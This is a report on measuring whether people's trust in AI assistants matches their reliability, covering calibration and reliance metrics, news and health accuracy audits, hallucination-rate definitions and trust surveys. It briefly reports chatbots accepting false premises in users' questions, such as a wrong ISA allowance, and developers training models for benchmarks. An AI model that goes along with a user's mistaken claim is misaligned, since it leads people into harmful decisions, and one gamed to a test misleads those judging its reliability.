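User B's estimates are more useful here, because he could avoid every wrong answer by following only those he rates above, say, 80%. But he would have to know to choose a threshold that high. If he followed every answer he thought more likely right than wrong, he would follow all 100, and his perfect discrimination would gain him nothing.

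The Brier score also depends on how accurate the assistant is. Someone who says 95% about every answer from an assistant that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. That is better than User B's score, even though this person can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Brier scores are therefore fair for comparing people who judged the same answers, but not people who used different assistants.

Calibration error can also be misleadingly low because errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin covers expectations from 80% to 100%. A user gives half of the answers in it an 82% chance of being correct, and all of them are correct. He gives the other half a 98% chance, and 80% of them are correct. His average expectation and the average accuracy are both 90%, so the calculated error is zero, though he was 18 points too low on one half and 18 points too high on the other.

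Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer answers. If a participant judges 40 answers and the researcher uses ten bins, each bin holds four answers on average. The share correct in a bin of four can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so someone who rightly expects 80% will always appear to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had too little data per person to avoid this, so they calculated calibration error for whole groups of participants, although they calculated AUC for each person.

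All these measures also apply only to the questions in the study. Steyvers and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that covered a range of the model's own confidence fairly evenly, so they included many on which its confidence was low. GPT-3.5, one of the models they tested, got 55% of its questions right. A participant who accurately judged how reliable the model is on the questions people ordinarily ask could have looked too trusting on this set.

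### From one user to a public

Suppose half the public expects an assistant to be right 100% of the time, half expects 60%, and it is actually right 80% of the time. The average expectation is exactly right, but each person's expectation is off by 20 points. People who expect too much may follow advice they should check, and people who expect too little may ignore advice that would help them.

To detect this, a researcher has to calculate each person's gap and ignore its sign before averaging. The average signed gap is zero here, but the average size of the gap is 20 points. This calculation is possible if a pollster publishes the full distribution of answers, but not if they publish only the mean.

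Calculating calibration error for a whole group can also hide individual errors. For example, two users might ask the same number of questions and give every answer an 80% chance of being correct. One asks about medicines, and all the answers she gets are correct. The other asks about law, and 60% of the answers he gets are correct. If a researcher combines their answers, the single bin has an expectation of 80% and an accuracy of 80%, so the calibration error is zero. The error is 0.20 for each user when calculated separately.

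Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. If people who trust assistants more also use better ones, expectations will on average be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, even if nobody can tell the two apart.

### Measuring reliance by what people do

To measure reliance, researchers have to observe whether people follow advice. One method is to work out the ideal behaviour in advance and count departures from it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate some of the images to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, the researchers could say that 18 images were too many to delegate and 10 were too few.

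A more common method is to ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then let the person revise the answer. If the answers are quantities, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

A person first guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, gets an estimate of 60 from an assistant and changes her answer to 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 minutes toward the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. If the advice equals her first answer, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

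The right weight depends on how accurate the two parties are. If their errors are independent and not biased in either direction, the best weight is 0.5 when the errors are equally large on average and 0.8 when the assistant's typical error is half the size of the user's. Without data on accuracy, nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.75 is too high or too low.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures, now widely used, for questions with a right and a wrong answer. Suppose Farah answers 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines on her own and gets 60 right. She then sees an assistant's answers, 80 of which are right, and makes her final choices.

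| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Number of questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Correct self-reliance |
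| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Farah's is 21 / (21 + 9) = 0.70. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Farah's is 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.30. Ideally both would be 1.

The two measures have to be read together. Farah switched in 70% of disagreements whether the advice was right or wrong, so her 0.70 is less good than it looks. She would have got the same scores by switching at random 70% of the time. Random switching can produce any pair of scores that add up to 1.

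Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 questions on which Farah and the assistant agreed from the start, because her answers to them don't show whether she relied on the assistant or on herself. If she thinks two medicines are safe together and keeps that answer after the assistant agrees, she would have given the same answer without it. The assistant's agreement may still have affected her in ways her answers don't show, for instance by persuading her not to ring a pharmacist.

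For the same reason, studies that record only a final answer can mislead. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that these studies can't distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason to record the first answer, which is that it matters whether wrong advice led someone to abandon a correct decision or they would have got it wrong alone.

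However, people often consult an assistant because they have no answer of their own, and having to commit to one first may change how they treat the advice. Measuring relative self-reliance also requires many cases of wrong advice. Farah's score is based on only 10 of her 100 questions, and a more accurate assistant would leave even fewer.

Researchers sometimes solve this by showing people more errors than the system really makes. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, trained two disease-screening models that were right 82% and 73% of the time in tests. They showed participants 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each. This gave them enough cases to calculate both measures, but the tools participants used were right only half the time. Their scores may be a poor guide to how people treat an assistant that is usually right.

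### Judging decisions by hindsight

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition leads to contradictions.

Farah's results point to opposite conclusions depending on how her reliance is measured. She ended with 74 correct answers, more than the 60 she got alone but fewer than the assistant's 80. She would have done better by always following the assistant, so by this measure she seems to have relied on it too little. But 17 of her 26 final errors came from accepting wrong advice and only 9 from rejecting correct advice, so by the usual definition, her main problem was relying on it too much.

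The definition classifies each decision by how it turned out, which the person couldn't know at the time. Guo and colleagues think it confuses forming a correct belief about how often the AI is right with deciding what to do in a particular case given the information available. It also treats all mistakes alike, even though following wrong advice is a larger error of judgement when the AI was much less likely than the person to be right than when the two were about equally likely to be right.

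Their alternative compares people with an ideally rational user who has the same information. Suppose that 28 of Farah's 40 disagreements with the assistant were about doses, and the assistant was right in 26 of them. The other 12 were about side effects, and Farah was right in 8. A rational user who knew these rates, but had no further clues about individual questions, would follow the assistant on doses and her own judgment on side effects. She would get 26 + 8 = 34 of the disagreements right. Adding the 50 questions on which both were right from the start gives a total of 84. She would follow two pieces of wrong advice and reject four pieces of correct advice. The usual definition would count all six as inappropriate reliance, although she could not have done better.

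Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the AI's answer. The rational user does so in 28 out of 40 disagreements, or 70%, which they call the appropriate level. They divide a person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is what even a rational user would lose if she had to follow the AI as often as this person did. Discrimination loss is the rest, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

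Farah's reliance level is also 70%, so she followed the assistant exactly as often as she should have and has no reliance loss. All ten of the correct answers she lost are discrimination loss. Greta gives the same first answers but always follows the assistant, so her loss is all reliance loss.

| | Reliance level | Correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational user | 70% | 84 | 0 | 0 |
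| Farah | 70% | 74 | 0 | 10 |
| Greta | 100% | 80 | 4 | 0 |

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most a rational user could gain from combining the two sources. Here that maximum is 4 answers, which is 84 minus the 80 anyone could get by always following the assistant.

The distinction affects what would help. Telling Farah the assistant's overall accuracy would probably not help her much, since she already relies on it to the right extent overall. She needs to know that it is more accurate about doses than about side effects.

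Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't improved results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

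In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by also considering the participants' opinions. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a single score for appropriate reliance isn't enough. Explanations raised that score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A person who follows more advice, right or wrong, will get a higher score whenever most of the advice is right.

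A weakness of Guo and colleagues' method is that it requires an estimate of what a rational user could have known. In experiments with long texts, every case is different, so researchers can't use repeated cases to calculate rates like those for doses and side effects. For their main results, Guo and colleagues therefore used an upper limit, in which the rational user in effect knows whether the person or the AI was right each time. In the example, that would raise the target from 84 to 90 and bring back the hindsight that they object to. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower limit, and reached the same conclusions. That makes the findings more credible, but the size of a discrimination loss still depends on the method.

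### What studies actually measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025. The most common measure was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance, and only one used weight of advice. The review's list of measures includes neither calibration error nor AUC, partly because it selected studies of behaviour.

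They conclude that researchers have not yet agreed on measures, and the word "over-reliance" is a good example. In the most common sense, it is the share of wrong advice that a person ends up accepting, whatever she thought at first. Farah accepted 17 out of 20 pieces, or 85%. If we count only cases in which she was right at first, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The appendix to the review divides those same 7 cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 17.5%. These are all reasonable things to calculate, but a reader who compared "over-reliance" across papers without checking the formulas could be badly misled. (The appendix also prints the formula for weight of advice upside down.)

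Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for an answer before giving them advice, so their measures can at least distinguish relying on the advice from already agreeing with it. But 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured reliance in one-off interactions, so they provide little evidence of how reliance develops with use.

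Nearly all these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it, which is the largest gap for AI assistants. Raees and Papangelis found very little work on measures for generative AI, whose answers often have no single correct version. For example, an assistant's reply about a headache may name the right illness but recommend the wrong action. A user who believes the diagnosis but ignores the recommendation has neither accepted nor rejected the reply. Researchers could score the two separately, but they would first have to decide which parts of a reply count as advice.

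## How reliable are AI assistants on the questions people ask them?

To measure calibration, researchers need to know how often the assistant is right, and studies disagree widely about this. In mid-2025, journalists found a significant fault in 45% of the news answers they checked from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In February 2026, the best of six chatbots correctly answered 95.6% of questions about that day's news. Assistants improved in the meantime, but much of the difference comes from researchers' choices about what to ask, which version to test, who grades the answers and what counts as an error.

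### The EBU and BBC study

The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the four assistants in 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 core questions, which were based on their audiences' searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Some added questions of local interest. The broadcasters used the free versions on default settings, to match what most people see, and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

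A team of 271 journalists then rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. In late May, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as pope in an answer to at least one broadcaster, though he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

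Of the 2,709 answers to core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Including minor issues, 81% of the answers had a problem.

The sourcing category covers answers with no sources and answers whose links don't support the claim, so an answer can be true and still fail. Without this category, the headline figure would lie somewhere between 20%, the share with accuracy problems, and 45%. Excluding it affects the ranking of the assistants more than it affects the headline figure. The last column below, calculated from the EBU's published counts, covers factual accuracy but not the accuracy of quotations.

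| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but best on factual accuracy. It lost that advantage on quotations, and when they are included, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. Without Gemini, the headline figure would be about 34%.

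Whether sourcing faults should count depends on how the figure will be used. Readers who want to check an answer need working sources, and broadcasters have good reason to object when an assistant attributes false claims to them. But if a survey asks people whether they trust assistants to be accurate, the 20% figure matches their answers better than the 45% figure.

The graders also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names guarded against favouring one over another, but journalists could still grade all four too harshly. However, each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue for evidence, which should have removed some unfair marks.

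The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But the organisers of the second round had to choose their questions further ahead, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle less well. The samples were also small, at 362 and 237 answers. The 14-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems alone, from 31% to 25%, could well be.

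When the study came out, the EBU was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

### How the format of a question changes the score

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, arrived at the 95.6% in a very different way. Every day for two weeks they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages. Each question had five options and concerned a specific detail, such as the host city of a round of peace talks. Six chatbots then answered with web search switched on, and a program checked which option they had chosen. Gemini 3 Flash came first, just ahead of Grok 4 on 95.0%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.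 (Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage on questions it had written itself.)

Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when Suzgun and colleagues removed the five answer options from one day's news questions, making them more like the questions people ask assistants. Average accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other five languages (89% to 91%). The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned English-language pages with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one case in which the BBC's Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a model found an English trade website that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

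Scores dropped most on questions that contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues took questions from the US and Canada set and changed one fact in each, as a user who misremembered it might. Four leading chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on questions without errors scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

A test by Which?, a British consumer organisation, included a similar trap. Testers asked for advice about a tax-free savings account (an ISA) and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. According to TechRound, ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Meta AI had the lowest overall score on the test, at 55%. ChatGPT had the second lowest, at 64%, although it was the most used tool in an accompanying survey.

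An audit made up entirely of questions based on false claims will make an assistant look less reliable than it is in ordinary use. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asks chatbots about claims it has already shown to be false, and in 2025 the chatbots gave wrong answers 35% of the time. That figure is a useful measure of how easily chatbots repeat falsehoods, but it doesn't show how often their answers about news are wrong in general. Tests with no such questions make assistants look more reliable than they are, because real users do ask questions based on mistakes. A test should include flawed questions in the same proportion as people ask them, but none of these studies measured that proportion.

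The choice of grader limits which questions a study can include. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, but it can't judge a reply about whether Orbán is a dictator. Journalists can, but those in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to grade their open answers, which is cheaper, but the graders may share blind spots with the models they grade.

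### Guessing and the "hallucination rate"

A plain accuracy score treats declining to answer and giving a wrong answer alike. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by a company that compares AI models, separates them. It asks for facts in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, and reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. The third is called the hallucination rate:

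hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that answers most questions correctly can still have a high rate, because the rate covers only the few questions that remain.

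Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, had the best accuracy on the test at its highest setting, 79%, and the best net score, 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was over half. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates on the test's results page, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is next at 8%.

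The table compares Fable 5.2 with two hypothetical models. One has less knowledge than Fable 5.2 and usually declines to answer when uncertain. The other is small, has very little knowledge and declines most questions. The calculation ignores partial answers.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% | 67 |
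| Cautious model | 40 | 2 | 3% | 5% | 38 |
| Small model | 10 | 7 | 8% | 41% | 3 |

The small model has a far lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but someone reading one of the small model's answers is three times as likely to be misled. For research on trust, the most relevant figure is usually the share of wrong answers among those a model gives, because people can only trust or distrust answers they receive.

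*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that models without search have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. The results for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fit that argument, but the Gemini 4 models' result of 4% suggests that a developer can make a capable model decline to answer much more often.

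These percentages are a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions. The test is designed to cover obscure facts, and version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed.

Developers also publish their own hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the listed rate went from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the model's performance. The 2% for one version of Astra and the 59% for another can both be correct, because they come from different tests. To interpret a rate, we need to know which questions it covers and what it is a percentage of.

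### Weighing errors by harm

A net score includes a judgement about how bad errors are. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining costs nothing. A model with probability p of being right does better on average by answering if p is greater than k × (1 − p), which means

p > k / (1 + k)

Artificial Analysis sets the penalty k at 1, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That may suit low-stakes questions, such as those in a pub quiz. For a question about drug doses, we might set k at 9, and then the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and the cautious model 40 − 9 × 2 = 22, which reverses their ranking even though their answers are the same.

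Other tests weight errors differently. The EBU uses a simple weighting with two levels, "some" issues and "significant" issues. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

Errors on the same question can also differ greatly in harm. For example, one assistant might give wrong advice to 10 out of 100 people with headaches, each time sending a healthy person to hospital. Another might be wrong for only 4 out of 100, each time telling a seriously ill person to stay at home. If one missed emergency is as bad as 20 needless trips, the second assistant does eight times as much harm, and most people would be wise to trust it less even though it is more accurate. The figure of 20 is a value judgement, and reasonable researchers could choose different ones. It is therefore better to publish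 the counts for each kind of error, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### From test questions to real work

People also give assistants whole tasks, such as drafting a report. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists reasons why benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) may overstate how well assistants do such tasks. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI, tried models on the group's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects.

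In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated this with six models in November. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when people graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Someone who trusted the two equally because of their benchmark results would have misjudged at least one.

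The 65% is a share of the available points, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed none of the tasks to the full standard. Which measure better reflects reliability depends on what the user does with the work. An experienced researcher can finish a draft that is two-thirds right, but someone who sends it straight to a client needs it to meet the full standard. The tasks all come from one organisation with demanding standards, so the results may not apply to simpler office work.

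### In users' hands

All these tests leave out the person who asks the question. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much difference that person makes. They randomly assigned some participants to use one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told a control group to use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Everyone had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

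| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either measure, partly because they often left out important symptoms. The models also mentioned relevant conditions that participants then failed to include in their final answers.

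It is debatable whether this makes the assistants unreliable. An answer can be reasonable given what the user typed, and an assistant can't diagnose a symptom the user never mentioned. But patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and a good doctor asks about what is missing. To judge whether people are wise to consult an assistant, we need to compare how they do with it to how they would do without it. On that comparison, these three models brought no measurable benefit.

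All three are old models by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. Higher scores on medical tests would not show that the problem has gone, because the old models already scored very well when tested without human users. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the simulated results did not predict how real people would do. Only a new trial with people could establish whether current assistants do better.

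### Matching a reliability figure to a survey

A reliability test that will be compared with a trust survey should cover the same subject as the survey question, use the respondents' language, and run on the version of the assistant most of them have. It should ask open questions like the ones people ask, and report accuracy separately from sourcing. The Open Data Institute has built a benchmark of this kind, CitizenQuery-UK, for questions about British public services, and reports high levels of inconsistency in current systems. Inconsistency makes a test on any single day less informative.

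The test and the survey should also take place at the same time, which is difficult because assistants change quickly. When the EBU's journalists tested ChatGPT, it ran on GPT-4o by default, but OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5 by the time the results came out in October 2025. As of early 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded on AA-Omniscience was 56%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis later put Claude Fable 5.1 first with 67%, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 79% on the harder version of the test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Fable 5.2 came out about a year apart, so the best score rose by nearly two points a month. The free versions that most people use probably improve more slowly.

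Surveys run on a slower schedule. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), for example, is the latest edition of a yearly survey. Suppose people surveyed in January estimate exactly how often an assistant is right. If the assistant improves by two percentage points a month and a researcher tests it in July, those people will appear to undertrust it by 12 points.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a design that could avoid this. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and plans further reports over the following year. A researcher could compare a survey with the answers the chatbots gave on the days the pollster was interviewing. The first report covers only 22 questions, so a single question moves the score by four or five points. Even so, Full Fact's staff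 could see some chatbots present outdated rules as current, or give a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

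## How much do people say they trust AI assistants?

In surveys published in 2026, the share of people who say they trust what AI assistants tell them ranges from 20% to 76%. Both figures come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The 20% figure is for trust in news from AI chatbots among the general public in dozens of countries, while the 76% figure is for trust in advice among people who had asked AI for it. Both may well be right, because they cover different people's trust in different things.

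These figures show how many people say they trust AI assistants, not how often those people expect an assistant to be right, so they cannot be compared directly with an accuracy score.

### Trust in what?

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises the newest edition of the Reuters Institute's yearly survey on AI, which covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. For the previous edition, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries in June and July 2025. The institute also runs the much larger Digital News Report. Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered questions for the 2026 edition, according to *Global trust in news falls to lowest level since 2015* (Africa Eco News). The report's chapter on chatbots is *Emerging uses of AI chatbots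 for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026).

Pew surveyed US adults in the last week of August 2026. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% come across such summaries at least sometimes. Plainspoke (2026), a news digest, gives the sample size (5,166) and the results on trust. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. A 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI systems in general.

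| Object of trust | Who answered | Share who trust it | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in general | Adults in 47 countries | 46% | KPMG and Melbourne |
| ChatGPT | Adults in six countries | 29% | Reuters Institute, 2025 |
| News from AI chatbots | Adults worldwide | 20% | Reuters Institute, 2026 |
| News from AI chatbots | Chatbot users worldwide | 44% | Reuters Institute, 2026 |
| AI summaries in search results | US adults who have seen them | 58% "at least some" | Plainspoke, from Pew |
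| Health information from AI chatbots | UK online panel | 67% "at least somewhat" | Enock and Margetts |
| AI's answers, when used for news | People in nine countries who used it for news | 72% | Simon |
| AI's answers to factual questions | People in nine countries who asked some | 75% | Simon |

The worldwide figure of 20% mostly reflects non-users, only 17% of whom trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of users. For the average to be 20%, users must make up about 11% of the sample (0.11 × 44 + 0.89 × 17 ≈ 20). That is close to the 10% who get news from a chatbot each week, and far below the 51% who use chatbots for any purpose each week in the six countries Simon covers. The "users" are therefore probably people who use chatbots for news.

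Among people who use AI for news, the institute's two surveys still differ by 28 points (44% and 72%). The surveys covered different countries and asked about different things. The 72% figure measures trust in answers to people's own requests, while the 44% figure measures trust in news from chatbots in general. People could trust the answers they get more than they trust chatbots in general, just as someone can distrust politicians but trust their own representative. We can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the countries using the published figures.

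In countries with more trust in chatbot news, more people use it, and this relationship is considerably stronger than the one for social media. The Reuters Institute thinks trust affects whether people start using chatbots for news. Use could also build trust, and a survey taken at a single point in time isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

People answer more negatively when asked about AI companies or AI's effect on society. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that more Americans are using AI for information about their own health while remaining sceptical of AI companies. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots, but that those who expect AI to hurt society outnumber those who expect it to help. The Reuters Institute found a similar split in 2025: optimists about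 AI's effect on their own lives outnumbered pessimists in four of the six countries surveyed, but pessimists about its effect on society clearly outnumbered optimists in three, including the US. These results are a poor guide to how reliable people think assistants are, because someone who fears for people's jobs may still think ChatGPT's answers are excellent.

People who say they trust an assistant's answers may not mean that they expect the answers to be correct. When Simon and colleagues asked why people use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. One respondent in the 2025 survey said they trusted AI search answers because the result is "usually close to what I'm looking for". This respondent judged the answers good enough for the purpose, which a person could do even if the assistant were wrong fairly often.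 Others said they trusted AI answers as a first pass but would confirm them elsewhere if the subject was health or politics.

### Trust by subject and by source

The UK survey has the most detailed data on trust by subject. Enock and Margetts randomly assigned each participant two of six subjects. For each subject, participants rated how much they trusted AI chatbots and five other sources of information on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

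| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

About 670 people rated each subject, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about five points between two of them. The top four are too close to rank. Only the rating for personal relationships is far from the others, and answers on that subject are also the least likely to be simply right or wrong. If chatbots are much more accurate about public services than about law, people's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. We would need accuracy tests on the same subjects to find out.

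Participants generally trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, though on climate change they trusted chatbots more than friends and family. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media. This seems to contradict the Reuters Institute's 2025 finding that fewer people trusted ChatGPT than trusted the news in every country it surveyed except Argentina. In the UK, more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

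Part of the explanation is that the participants used chatbots more than the UK public does. Enock and Margetts recruited them through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for studies, and matched the sample to the UK population on age, gender and region. But 92.7% of participants had used a chatbot and about 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 58% and 35% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite. They acknowledge that their participants are probably more familiar with these tools than most people.

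We can roughly estimate how much this matters. Weekly users had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, depending on the subject. Odds are the share who trust divided by the share who don't, so this does not mean that weekly users were three or four times as likely to trust. If the ratio for health was 4, the overall figure of 67% corresponds to about 77% of weekly users and 46% of everyone else. In a population where 35% are weekly users, the overall figure would be

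0.35 × 77 + 0.65 × 46 ≈ 57%

Heavy use could account for about ten percentage points of the 67%. This estimate adjusts only for how often people use chatbots, and Prolific's members may differ from the public in other ways.

The response scale also affects the results. The chatbot question had no neutral option, so participants with lukewarm feelings had to choose among two degrees of trust, one low option and "not at all". The Reuters Institute offered "neither trust nor distrust", and between a quarter and a third of people chose it when asked about AI answers in search results. Half said they trusted those answers. Pew's 58% for search summaries counts everyone who trusts them "at least some", so comparing it with the institute's 50% doesn't show that trust is rising. Pew's own earlier figure of 53% is better evidence of a rise.

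A question about trust should mention accuracy if its answers will be compared with reliability. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* asked 5,630 people how much they trust or distrust "the accuracy of health information and advice" from AI tools or chatbots, with a neutral option in the middle. This wording lets someone who worries about privacy but thinks the advice is sound answer about accuracy alone.

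### People without an opinion

Another problem with asking about brands is that many people don't know them. In 2025, between 68% and 79% of people had heard of ChatGPT, depending on the country. Awareness of Google's Gemini ranged from 36% in Denmark to 59% in the US, and awareness of Microsoft's Copilot was below 30% in France, Japan and Argentina. People who have never heard of a product can't say they trust it, and many who recognise its name have no view.

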